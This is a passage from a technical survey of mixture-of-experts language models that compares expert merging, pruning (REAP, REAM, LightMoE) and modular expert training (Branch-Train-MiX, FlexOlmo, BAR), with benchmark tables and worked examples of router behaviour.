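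So and colleagues then trained a separate share for attention and for the feed-forward network in every layer, plus two others, for a total of 74. The resulting model averaged 76.5 per cent, compared with 76.0 for the Thinking version, and used 27 per cent fewer tokens. The shares differed widely between layers, so even in this small model the useful mix was more complicated than taking feed-forward networks from one parent and attention from the other.

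Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, reached the opposite conclusion about dense models. They replaced one type of component at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the corresponding components of a reasoning model trained from it. Replacing the output projection, the last matrix in each attention block, raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 6.7 to 20.0 per cent, close to the reasoning model's 23.3. Replacing the feed-forward networks reduced the score to zero and made the model produce nonsense.

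That gain is four more correct answers out of 30, and it largely disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model. A training experiment by Shao and Wu supports the argument more strongly. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, changing only the attention output projections, the normalisation, the embeddings and the final layer that scores the next token. It scored 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024, the same as a fully trained version, but 7.1 points lower than that version on GPQA Diamond. Attention can evidently hold much of a new reasoning skill if the developer trains it there.

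Two papers give less direct evidence for the role of feed-forward networks, since neither isolates them. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025) reports that a method for moving mathematical reasoning into a vision-language model selected mostly feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning changed the outputs of feed-forward networks slightly more than those of attention, but both changes were spread smoothly across the layers.

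The first hypothesis is therefore plausible for R1 if "central" means that the routed experts account for a large part of the improvement. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that R1's reasoning is stored only in those experts.

### Can V3-0324's other parts work with R1's experts?

The second hypothesis is that V3-0324's remaining parts can coordinate R1's experts without a substantial loss. R1T is direct evidence for this, at least for this pair of models. It can reason, so V3-0324's routers must send tokens to R1's experts well enough for that. Klagges and colleagues do not report how often those routers chose the experts that R1 would have used, so some of R1T's shortfall may come from routing.

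Full merging also averages the routers, which creates another risk. Suppose a layer selects one expert, and two fine-tuned routers give experts A, B and C the following scores for the same token vector.

| | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First router | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Second router | 0 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | B |

The merged router selects an expert that neither original would have used.

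Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, found a large disagreement of this kind. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMoE on maths and another on code, then merged them using WUDI, a method that reduces interference between the two sets of changes. For each token, the merged model's routing differed from the source models' in an average of 8.02 of OLMoE's 16 layers. Giving the merged model a source model's routers substantially recovered its performance on that model's task. Putting the merged routers into the source models worsened their performance.

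Their remedy, Hessian-Aware Router Calibration (HARC), adjusts only the merged routers. It runs sample text through the merged model and looks for router weights that reproduce the source routers' probabilities. For one token, it approximates the mismatch as

½ (z_m − z)ᵀ H (z_m − z), with H = diag(r) − r rᵀ.

Here z and z_m are the scores from the source and merged routers, and r is the source router's list of probabilities. The matrix H makes errors count more for experts the router is likely to select. HARC adds up these mismatches over the sample text from both tasks and, one layer at a time, solves for the router weights that minimise the total.

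| Merging method | Maths | Code | Overall | Overall with HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merge (two separate models) | 43.37 | 36.73 | 40.05 | Not applicable |
| Weight averaging | 41.20 | 27.67 | 34.43 | 34.93 |
| TIES | 41.08 | 31.19 | 36.13 | 36.67 |
| WUDI | 43.44 | 32.73 | 38.08 | 38.96 |

Huang and colleagues regard misrouting as the main cause of the losses, but the results of their repair, HARC, only partly support that view. HARC recovered 45 per cent of the overall loss with WUDI, but only 14 per cent with TIES and 9 per cent with plain averaging. Either it left much of the misrouting in place, or the averaged experts and attention caused most of the damage. The separate router swap is better evidence that routing matters than the size of HARC's gains.

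Averaging also cut the score on HumanEval+, a programming test, from 33.5 to 20.3 per cent. A merge that added a third OLMoE model, fine-tuned for chat, averaged 40.2 across all three skills, compared with 47.0 for the separate models. The merged models still worked, so these results do not strictly contradict TNG's finding that no merge was broken, but they show that a working merge can lose much of a skill. R1T avoided one source of trouble by keeping V3-0324's routers intact.

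### Why the versions need a common ancestor

An expert's number is arbitrary. If a developer swaps experts 17 and 40 in a layer, along with their router vectors, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. A layer with 256 experts can store them in about 10⁵⁰⁷ different orders. When two such models are trained from different random starting points, nothing makes their experts end up in the same order, so expert 17 in one model need not correspond to expert 17 in the other.

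Combining two models' experts by number can fail if the models store them in different orders. Suppose a layer has two experts, and in the first model expert 1 computes 2x and expert 2 computes −2x. The second model computes the same function but stores the experts in the opposite order. Averaging the experts that have the same number gives two experts that always output zero. Using the first model's router with the second model's experts also fails, because the router sends each token to the wrong expert.

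Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts from a model whose experts are already numbered. V3-0324 and R1 both inherited their numbering from V3, and ordinary training doesn't renumber experts. Expert 17 in V3-0324 therefore began as the same network as expert 17 in R1, though training may have changed either one.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, studied how to match experts without this advantage. They prove that, for softmax routers and under certain technical conditions, reordering the experts and adding the same amount to every expert's score are the only changes to the routing that preserve an MoE layer's function. For sparse models, the proof covers layers in which at least two experts run. Reordering the neurons inside an expert also preserves the function, but the proof does not cover this.

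Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. With loss L and weights θ_A and θ_B, the barrier between them is the largest value of

L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − [tL(θ_A) + (1 − t)L(θ_B)]

for any t between 0 and 1. A barrier near zero means that mixing the models in any proportion does little harm.

To find a suitable order, Tran and colleagues compare every expert in one model with every expert in the other, using either their router vectors or their internal weights. They choose the pairing with the smallest total difference, then align the neurons within each pair. Four experts have only 24 possible orders, so they checked them all. The order their method chose ranked between second and fifth on average, and its barrier was almost as low as the best order's. Poor orders could be nearly as bad as mixing the models without matching.

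These experiments are far from merging two unrelated language models. Tran and colleagues replaced feed-forward networks in small image and language models with new MoE layers of up to 16 experts, and trained only those layers, starting each copy from different random weights. The rest of the model was the same in both copies. In unrelated models, attention and embeddings would differ too, so even correctly paired experts would receive vectors they had not learned to process.

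*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that if an Instruct and a Thinking model come from the same pre-trained model, every model on the straight line between their weights should have a loss at most slightly above that of the worse parent. This argument does not cover R1T, because R1T is not on the line between its parents. Models on the line mix all weights in the same proportion, whereas R1T takes one group of weights entirely from R1 and the rest entirely from V3-0324. Its loss could be high even if the loss is low all along the line.

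Shao and Wu put a reasoning model's feed-forward networks into the model it was directly descended from. The combined model wrote nonsense, even though their common ancestry meant that the parts corresponded. Shao and Wu suspect that differences in normalisation are one reason such swaps become less useful in larger models. Normalisation rescales the vectors that enter each component, so a swapped-in network can receive inputs of the wrong scale even when every neuron matches the one it replaced.

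## Merging experts inside one model and what is lost

Developers also merge similar experts within a single model to make it smaller. All the experts have to stay in memory, and *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct takes up 61.1 GB. Another way to shrink a model is pruning, which means deleting some of its experts.

Pruning experts is an older approach than merging them. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) traces pruning to work from 2022 that deleted experts during fine-tuning until one remained. A 2023 method removed up to 80 per cent of a model's experts without further training. Merging then did better than pruning on multiple-choice tests, and researchers have disagreed since about which approach is better.

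### How merging works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Merge, Then Compress*, introduced a recipe called M-SMoE, which many later methods build on.

1. Reorder the neurons inside each expert so that similar neurons have the same position in every expert.
2. Run sample text through the model and keep the most frequently selected experts as the centres of groups.
3. Assign every other expert to the centre whose router scores are most similar to its own on that text.
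4. Replace each group with one expert, whose weights are W = Σ αᵢWᵢ / Σ αᵢ. Here αᵢ is how often the router selected expert i.
5. Send the merged expert all the tokens that would have gone to any member of the group, and add up the members' gate values.

The first step stops the average from mixing unrelated neurons, but experts in one layer are still harder to merge than two versions of the same expert, because they usually start from different random weights and learn from different tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Lasby and colleagues found that the weights of experts grouped for merging were much further apart than a single expert's weights before and after instruction training.

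A small example shows what averaging loses. Suppose a layer runs two experts with one neuron each. Expert 1 computes 4 × max(0, x₁) and expert 2 computes 2 × max(0, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the token's vector. Averaging their weights equally gives a single expert that computes 3 × max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂).

| | Token (2, −1) | Token (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of expert 1 | 8 | 0 |
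| Output of expert 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gate values | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Router's weighted sum | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Equal average of the two outputs | 4 | 2 |
| Output of the merged expert | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The merged expert does not even produce the average of the two outputs, because the negative entry cancels part of the positive one before the neuron applies its maximum. *MergeMoE* (2025) addresses this by treating merging as combining the experts' outputs and fitting extra matrices to do so.

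Even if the merged expert produced the average of the two experts' outputs, it would still be wrong, because the original router gave expert 1 most of the weight for the first token and expert 2 most of the weight for the second. After merging, the router has one gate value for both experts and can only make their combined output larger or smaller.

### The argument for pruning

Lasby and colleagues turn this second loss into a formula. For experts 1 and 2, let r = g₁/(g₁ + g₂) be expert 1's share of their combined gate value. The pair originally contributes

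(g₁ + g₂) [r E₁(x) + (1 − r) E₂(x)].

Merging replaces r, which varies from token to token, with a fixed number α. The average squared error is then the average over tokens of

(g₁ + g₂)² (r − α)² ‖E₁(x) − E₂(x)‖².

In the example, the first token needs α = 0.9 and the second needs α = 0.2, so no fixed value works for both. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts compute the same function.

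Pruning leaves the surviving experts unchanged, and the router can still weight each one separately. It causes an error only when a token would have gone to the deleted expert. The router then selects the next expert in its ranking, whose contribution replaces the deleted expert's. In models with many small experts, each contribution tends to be small and the proportions in which the router mixes experts vary a lot, so Lasby and colleagues expect pruning to do less damage there.

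They acknowledge that neither method is better in every case. Their formula also treats the merged expert as a fixed mix of outputs, which only approximates averaging weights. *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression* (2026) points out that pruning also has an unavoidable error, because the best gate values after a deletion depend on what the deleted expert would have output.

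Measurements in *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) suggest that both methods face the same difficulty. In three MoE models, the outputs of experts selected for the same token were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.040 to 0.045. When two outputs have similar lengths, replacing one with the other gives a smaller error than removing it only if their cosine similarity exceeds about 0.5.

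### What REAP's experiments found

REAP, a pruning method by Lasby and colleagues, deletes the experts with the lowest scores. It uses the same score as UMoE, the average of gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over the tokens routed to an expert. Because the average excludes all other tokens, a specialist that rarely runs can still score highly.

They tested seven models with 21 billion to one trillion parameters, deleting 25 or 50 per cent of the experts in each layer without training afterwards. On the five smaller models, they compared REAP with M-SMoE and HC-SMoE, a merging method that groups experts by their average outputs. The table gives percentage scores for two of these models at 50 per cent compression.

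| Model | Method | Code | Creative writing | Maths | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Uncompressed | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | M-SMoE | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | REAP | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Uncompressed | 58.0 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | M-SMoE | 28.4 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
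| GLM-4.5-Air | HC-SMoE | 41.9 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | REAP | 51.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 55.4 |

REAP was far better at writing code, while HC-SMoE was slightly better at multiple-choice questions. This helps explain why earlier studies, which relied on multiple choice, favoured merging. The differences were much smaller at 25 per cent compression. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, M-SMoE scored 53.7 on code and 88.6 on maths, compared with 55.1 and 88.8 for REAP.

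Pruning half the experts of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, lowered its average code score only from 63.1 to 62.4. But its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5 to 16.4, and its multiple-choice score from 78.0 to 64.3, so the pruned experts mattered for other tasks. Pruning the least frequently selected experts instead lowered the code score to 5.6.

The sample text used for scoring matters just as much. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web text instead of code, some compressed models could no longer produce coherent code.

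### The best reply from the merging side

Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *REAM*, object that the argument against merging assumes summed gate values, which merging does not require. Their method, REAM, combines merging with REAP's scores:

1. Keep the highest-scoring experts as centres.
2. Starting with the top centre, let each one absorb up to C of the remaining experts, choosing those most similar to it.
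3. Align the neurons and average each group's weights, giving higher-scoring experts more influence.
4. Keep only the centres' router vectors, as pruning would.
5. Run the sample text through the compressed layer before moving on to the next one, so that later layers are scored on the inputs they will actually receive.

REAM leaves most centres unchanged. For example, when it reduces Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 128 to 96 experts per layer with C = 16, it merges 32 experts into two centres and leaves the other 94 centres as they were.

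At this compression rate, REAM averaged 69.8 on six tests that require written answers, compared with 68.6 for REAP and 70.9 for the original model. Each method used the best of ten mixtures of sample text. REAM's lead over REAP depends on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Without that test, REAP averages 72.3 and REAM 71.8. At 50 per cent compression, REAP led 62.8 to 60.7.

REAM did better on three larger models at 25 per cent, where it led REAP by about two points on average and by 0.7 to 1.1 points without AIME. On Qwen3-Coder-Next it matched the original model's 72.9. However, these comparisons used step 5 only for REAM. Without that step, REAM's score on Qwen3-Coder-Next fell to 69.0, below REAP's 70.7, so the advantage may come more from the updated scoring than from merging.

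The case for merging is stronger when the developer cannot predict how people will use the model. With sample text without code, REAP and REAM both scored 2.4 per cent on HumanEval at 25 per cent compression, while HC-SMoE scored 92.1 per cent. Across the ten mixtures, HC-SMoE's average varied by 3.5 points, compared with about 21 for REAP and 22 for REAM.

### Tests on a company's own tasks

Rasymas and Kvedaras compared REAP and REAM on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, updating the scores layer by layer for both methods. They compressed two models by 25 and 50 per cent. REAP was significantly better in 16 of the 20 comparisons and REAM in two. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct at 25 per cent:

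| Task | Uncompressed | REAP | REAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting mentions of colours or fonts | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Extracting brand names | 64.8 | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| Categorising products | 81.7 | 80.7 | 76.7 |
| Describing web domains | 93.5 | 80.5 | 62.4 |
| Writing email templates | 70.2 | 71.1 | 40.9 |

About 90 per cent of REAM's loss on email templates came from outright failures, such as invalid files and layouts that broke on phones. The templates without such failures scored 75.0, almost as high as the original model's 79.2. On domain descriptions, 39.6 per cent of REAM's non-English answers began with the English word "This" from the prompt before continuing in the right language. The figure was 11.5 per cent for REAP and 3.3 per cent for the original model.

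REAM and REAP keep nearly the same experts, so the likely cause is how REAM alters some of them. In each layer, this version merges the 32 removed experts into the three highest-scoring ones, averaging two of those three with 15 lower-scoring experts each. Smaller groups might do less harm, but Rasymas and Kvedaras did not test them. They also used their own adaptation of REAM and one set of sample text for each model, mostly in English.

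Other comparisons also favour pruning, but by smaller margins. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that, at 25 per cent compression, pruning with REAP loses 5.31 points and merging with REAM loses 6.05. The evidence favours pruning when a model has to write long or exactly formatted answers and the developer has suitable sample text. It doesn't show that merging must fail, because the formula that predicts merging error does not cover REAM.

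### LightMoE's gradual replacement

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *LightMoE*, neither delete the less important experts nor make them identical. Their method compresses a model while fine-tuning it for a task:

1. Add up each expert's gate values on the task's training data and select the experts with low totals, taking more of them from early layers than from late ones.
2. Group the selected experts and average each group's weights to form a shared base.
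3. Give each selected expert its own low-rank correction, BA, as in LoRA.
4. Fade out the original weights during fine-tuning, then delete them.

During the fade, each selected expert uses the weights

W* = βW + (1 − β)W_shared + BA.

At first β is 1 and B is zero, so the model behaves exactly as before. β then falls steadily to zero within the first 10 to 50 per cent of training. When β reaches 0.5, an expert with an original weight of 0.030 and a shared weight of 0.020 uses 0.025 plus its correction. The router keeps a separate entry for every replaced expert, so it can still choose between them and weight them independently.

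Hao and colleagues tested LightMoE on OLMoE using five tasks, including maths, code and Cherokee translation. LoRA fine-tuning without compression averaged 55.5. In the table, MC-SMoE is M-SMoE followed by further compression, and every method includes fine-tuning.

| Method | 30% compression | 40% compression | 50% compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightMoE | 55.3 | 53.0 | 48.1 |
| Immediate replacement with LoRA modules, no shared base | 52.6 | 50.1 | 44.3 |
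| MC-SMoE | 53.4 | 47.3 | 42.5 |
| HC-SMoE | 46.8 | 38.4 | 34.0 |

The losses at 50 per cent were uneven. LightMoE scored 74.2 on recognising users' intentions, slightly above uncompressed LoRA, but only 13.5 on translation, where LoRA scored 29.2. Its common-sense score was 48.1, compared with 60.6 before any fine-tuning. Small corrections trained on one task therefore did not replace everything the original experts contributed. The experiments cover one model and do not include REAP.

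### What the compressed model still contains

Nobody can recover the original weights from the merged model alone. If two weights were averaged to 0.020, they could have been 0.010 and 0.030, 0.015 and 0.025, or any other pair with the same mean. Knowing each expert's share of the average does not help, because that leaves one equation with two unknowns. Recovering an expert by subtraction, as in the Assembly of Experts example, would also require saved copies of all the other experts in its group and a record of how the neurons were reordered.

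Pruning removes an expert's weights entirely but leaves the remaining experts unchanged. To reverse it exactly, a developer needs saved copies of the deleted experts and their router vectors. To reverse REAM, the developer also needs the pre-merge weights of the centres, which are the experts that absorbed others.

*PuzzleMoE* (Zhao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) merges experts in pairs so that each expert can be rebuilt approximately, but its exact weights are lost. For each merged weight, the method stores a few extra bits that record the weight's sign in each expert and which of the two experts use it. Where two weights have similar sizes, it stores their average size. Otherwise it keeps the more important weight and sets the other to zero. For example, if the original weights are 0.010 and −0.012, the model can rebuild them as 0.011 and −0.011. If they are 0.020 and 0.002 and the first matters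 more, it rebuilds them as 0.020 and 0.

LightMoE can be reversed only while the developer still has the original experts. The corrections start at zero and are then trained on the new task, so they do not preserve the difference between an expert and its shared base.

Further training can recover some of the behaviour a model lost in compression, but not its original weights. *RAZOR* (2026) describes Router KD, which trains only the routers so that the compressed model's next-token probabilities more closely match the original model's. This method also needs the original model, from which a developer could restore the missing experts exactly.

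## Adding, upgrading and removing separately trained experts

Once several experts have been merged into one, a developer can't recover any of them without saved copies. A developer who expects to replace or remove a skill later can instead train a separate expert for each skill and keep each one whole in the final model, usually by upcycling, which means building an MoE model out of dense ones. Whether deleting an expert restores the earlier model depends on how much else training that expert changed.

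### Branch-Train-MiX

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) introduced BTX, a method intended to train a model on several domains without keeping all the computers synchronised.

1. Copy a dense model once for each domain.
2. Train each copy separately on its own domain.
3. Put the copies' feed-forward networks side by side as the experts of an MoE model, average all their other weights and add new routers.
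4. Train the whole model on data from all the domains.

In these models, each domain has one expert in every layer, and that set of experts was trained together. Researchers call such a set "the code expert" or "the maths expert", whereas an ordinary MoE model has no single "Python expert".

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on maths, code and Wikipedia. The code copy's score rose from 12.8 to 31.7 on HumanEval but fell from 58.5 to 29.9 on TriviaQA. They added the original Llama-2 as a fourth expert to keep general knowledge in the combined model, then trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens.

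Averaging attention weights is based on the assumption that attention specialises less than the feed-forward networks do. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, found only weak support for this. They compared the weights of different domain models, each with 3 billion parameters, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.018 for attention, 0.012 for feed-forward networks and 0.147 for embeddings.

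The joint training in step 4 requires all the data in one place. It also makes BTX hard to reverse, because training on the code data changes attention, the routers and the other experts, and deleting the code expert afterwards would leave those changes behind.

### FlexOlmo's frozen anchor

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the joint training. It is meant for organisations such as hospitals, which may be willing to contribute to a model but cannot share their data and may want to withdraw it later.

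1. Train a dense model on public data.
2. Give each data owner a copy, converted into an MoE model with two experts. Both experts start with the public model's feed-forward weights.
3. Have the owner freeze attention, the other inherited parts and one of the experts, called the anchor. The owner trains only the second expert and its router vector on the private data.
4. Put all the owners' experts next to the anchor in one model and stack their router vectors to form its routers.

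Each new expert learns to work with the same anchor and attention weights, so experts that were never trained together can still be combined in one model. In a test with four experts, including the anchor, the combined model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 without this coordinated training.

An owner initializes its router vector by averaging the embeddings that a separate model produces for 1,000 private documents. The owner then trains the vector together with the expert. The anchor's router vector stays frozen, so every owner measures scores against the same reference.

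The weakness is that the maths vector has competed only with the anchor's vector, never with the vector for news. It may therefore score too highly on text from other domains. Shi and colleagues add a negative bias bᵢ to each new expert's score, so that expert i outranks the anchor only when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_anchor · x.

Leaving out the bias lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8. Starting from random router vectors as well lowered it to 44.4.

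If the owners agree, the developer can also train the routers briefly on public texts that resemble the private data. This raised the average score to 47.8. An ordinary MoE model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 with twice as much computation and all the data. Keeping the data separate therefore reduced performance modestly.

The full model has the anchor and seven domain experts, and runs four of the eight for each token. Shi and colleagues simulated the private data with datasets such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. The second column of scores comes from models trained on the matching domain alone.

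| Test | Public model | Domain model | FlexOlmo, no router training | FlexOlmo, routers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Five question-answering tests | 58.8 | Not applicable | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | Not applicable | 51.3 | 52.4 |

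### Withdrawing an expert from FlexOlmo

To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert from every layer, along with its router vectors. If the developer skipped the optional router training, no other part of the model has learned from that data, so the remaining model is exactly the one the developer would have built without that owner. Deleting all seven domain experts leaves only the anchor, with a gate value of one, which restores the public model.

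As with pruning, the router replaces the removed expert with the next one in its ranking. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks stayed largely the same.

Removing the news expert was a mild test, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though Shi and colleagues had filtered news articles out of its training data. Removing the maths expert would be a harder test, since the public model scored only 8.2 in maths.

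The news result also shows that removing data does not necessarily remove a skill. Deleting the expert guarantees that the private articles no longer influence the model, but the model can still write news. That guarantee would not be enough for a developer who had put hazardous knowledge into a separate expert in order to remove it.

The optional router training makes the reversal less exact. It adjusts all the router vectors together, including the anchor's, so the remaining vectors keep adjustments made while the deleted expert was present. The developer can avoid this by saving the vectors before router training, then repeating the training from those vectors without the deleted expert.

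An owner who contributes an expert also reveals a little of the data used to train it. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original text. The extraction rate was 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the maths expert, compared with 1.6 per cent for a dense model trained on the maths data and 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen the data. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one document.

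### BAR's three stages

FlexOlmo adds experts during pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Using their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), they started with a dense 7-billion-parameter chat model and added experts for maths, code, safety and tool use (writing structured calls to other programs).

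In the first stage, they train each domain expert in its own two-expert model. The anchor has the chat model's feed-forward weights and stays frozen. The new expert starts from an earlier version of those weights, from before post-training. It then goes through up to three phases, which gradually free more of the shared parameters:

| Phase | Training material | Shared parameters that can change | Domains |
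|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Large amounts of domain text | None | Maths, code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, both domain-specific and general | Embeddings and output head | All four |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems whose answers a program can check | All | Maths, code |

The output head is the final layer, which scores every possible next token.

In the second stage, they combine the four new experts and the anchor into one model, averaging any shared parameters that differ between the four training runs. In the third stage, they train only the routers, using 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

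Morrison and colleagues first froze all the shared parameters, as FlexOlmo does, but this failed. Tool use relies on special tokens that mark function calls. Each token has one vector in the embeddings and another in the output head. If the model has never used a token, freezing both layers stops it from learning useful vectors for that token. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 when both layers were trainable but 20.3 when they were frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model without any tool-use training.

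Reinforcement learning on maths failed in a similar way. When the shared parameters were frozen, the reward did not rise during training.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that pre-training mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can store, while post-training also has to change how the model uses attention. The tool-use result supports only the narrower claim that post-training has to change more than the feed-forward networks, because it came from unfreezing the embeddings and output head rather than attention.

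Fanì and Ersoy's experiments fit the first half of the explanation. They combined small models trained on ordinary text from different domains and compared the combined models with the separate ones at predicting text. With 1 billion parameters, the combined model reached 92.7 per cent of the separate models' performance when their training had changed all the weights, and 92.6 per cent when it had changed only the feed-forward networks. With 115 million parameters, training only the feed-forward networks gave slightly better results.

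### How BAR compares with retraining

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with several other ways of adding the same four skills. The overall score also includes tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
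| Retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Continued post-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Dense merging, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Dense merging after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

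The fairest comparison is with the retrained model that also had mid-training, since BAR's maths and code experts had it too. BAR scored 1.4 points lower overall, mainly because it was weaker at code and chat. But that kind of retraining requires the original pre-training checkpoint and all the mid-training data, which most developers don't have.

Averaging whole dense models after mid-training produced a model that barely worked, probably because the original models' weights had diverged too far. BAR averages only the weights outside the experts, which stay frozen during mid-training and so have less opportunity to diverge.

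BAR loses much of the usual efficiency of an MoE model because it runs all five experts for every token and adds another full set of feed-forward networks for each new domain. The overall score was 48.2 with four experts running but fell to 36.8 with three.

### Adding experts and replacing one

Morrison and colleagues also built the model up one expert at a time:

| Experts in addition to the anchor | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
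|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Maths | 38.9 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Maths, code | 42.3 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Maths, code, tool use | 46.5 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each new expert greatly improved performance in its own domain and did little harm to the skills added before it. Maths performance fell by only 1.7 points as the model gained three more experts.

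The experts are less specialised than their names suggest. Adding the maths expert alone raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5, perhaps because its training included general example answers. The model with the other three experts but no safety expert therefore still scored 74.9 on safety.

To test an upgrade, Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Its chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than 0.5. In the two-expert models, the same upgrade had raised the code score by 20.7 points, so about four fifths of the improvement carried over to the combined model. In another test, adding reinforcement learning to the maths expert raised the combined model's maths score from 43.2 to 56.2.

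To replace a BAR expert, the developer has to swap its files, average the shared parameters again and retrain the routers. The other experts' weights stay the same.

BAR mainly reduces the compute needed for training. A developer who adds four domains one after another trains four experts with BAR, whereas retraining on all the domains each time means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data. However, each BAR run takes somewhat more compute than training a dense model because it involves two experts. Upgrading the anchor also takes a lot of compute because every domain expert must be retrained.

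### Why chat got worse despite the frozen anchor

BAR's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, even though the anchor kept the chat model's feed-forward weights. Freezing an expert preserves what it computes for a given input, but not its share of the layer's output, which depends on its gate value. In the initial model, the anchor's network in effect has a gate value of one. Suppose the router scores the anchor two points higher than each of the four other experts. The softmax then gives the anchor a gate value of e²/(e² + 4) = 0.65 and the new experts the remaining 0.35, so the layer's output changes even if its input is the same.

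BAR's scores at separate stages suggest that changes to attention are not the main cause. After supervised fine-tuning, before attention had changed or the models had been averaged, each of the four two-expert models already scored between 38.1 and 40.9 on chat. Reinforcement learning then raised the chat score by 1.6 points in the maths model and 0.9 in the code model.

The new experts themselves may be responsible. The initial chat model had been trained with reinforcement learning to follow precise instructions, a skill that one of the two chat tests measures, but the new experts started from weights that predate this training. They did learn from general example answers, which helped a great deal. Without these examples, the maths model's chat score was only 15.7.

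The two retrained dense models lost 5.0 and 5.7 points on chat, about half as much as BAR did. The new training data or methods, rather than the use of separate experts, therefore probably account for about half of BAR's loss.

FlexOlmo shows that new experts can interfere even when all the shared parameters except the routers stay frozen. Before router training, it averaged 53.2 on five question-answering tests, below the public model's 58.8. Router training raised the average to 59.8, so the model still had the knowledge but had been combining its experts badly.

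Researchers have found the same problem in other kinds of model. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model learns to recognise new classes over time, the router may send examples of earlier classes to newly added experts. *On Token's Dilemma* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models can forget earlier tasks through routing drift even when the old experts are frozen.

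### Steering new material to new experts

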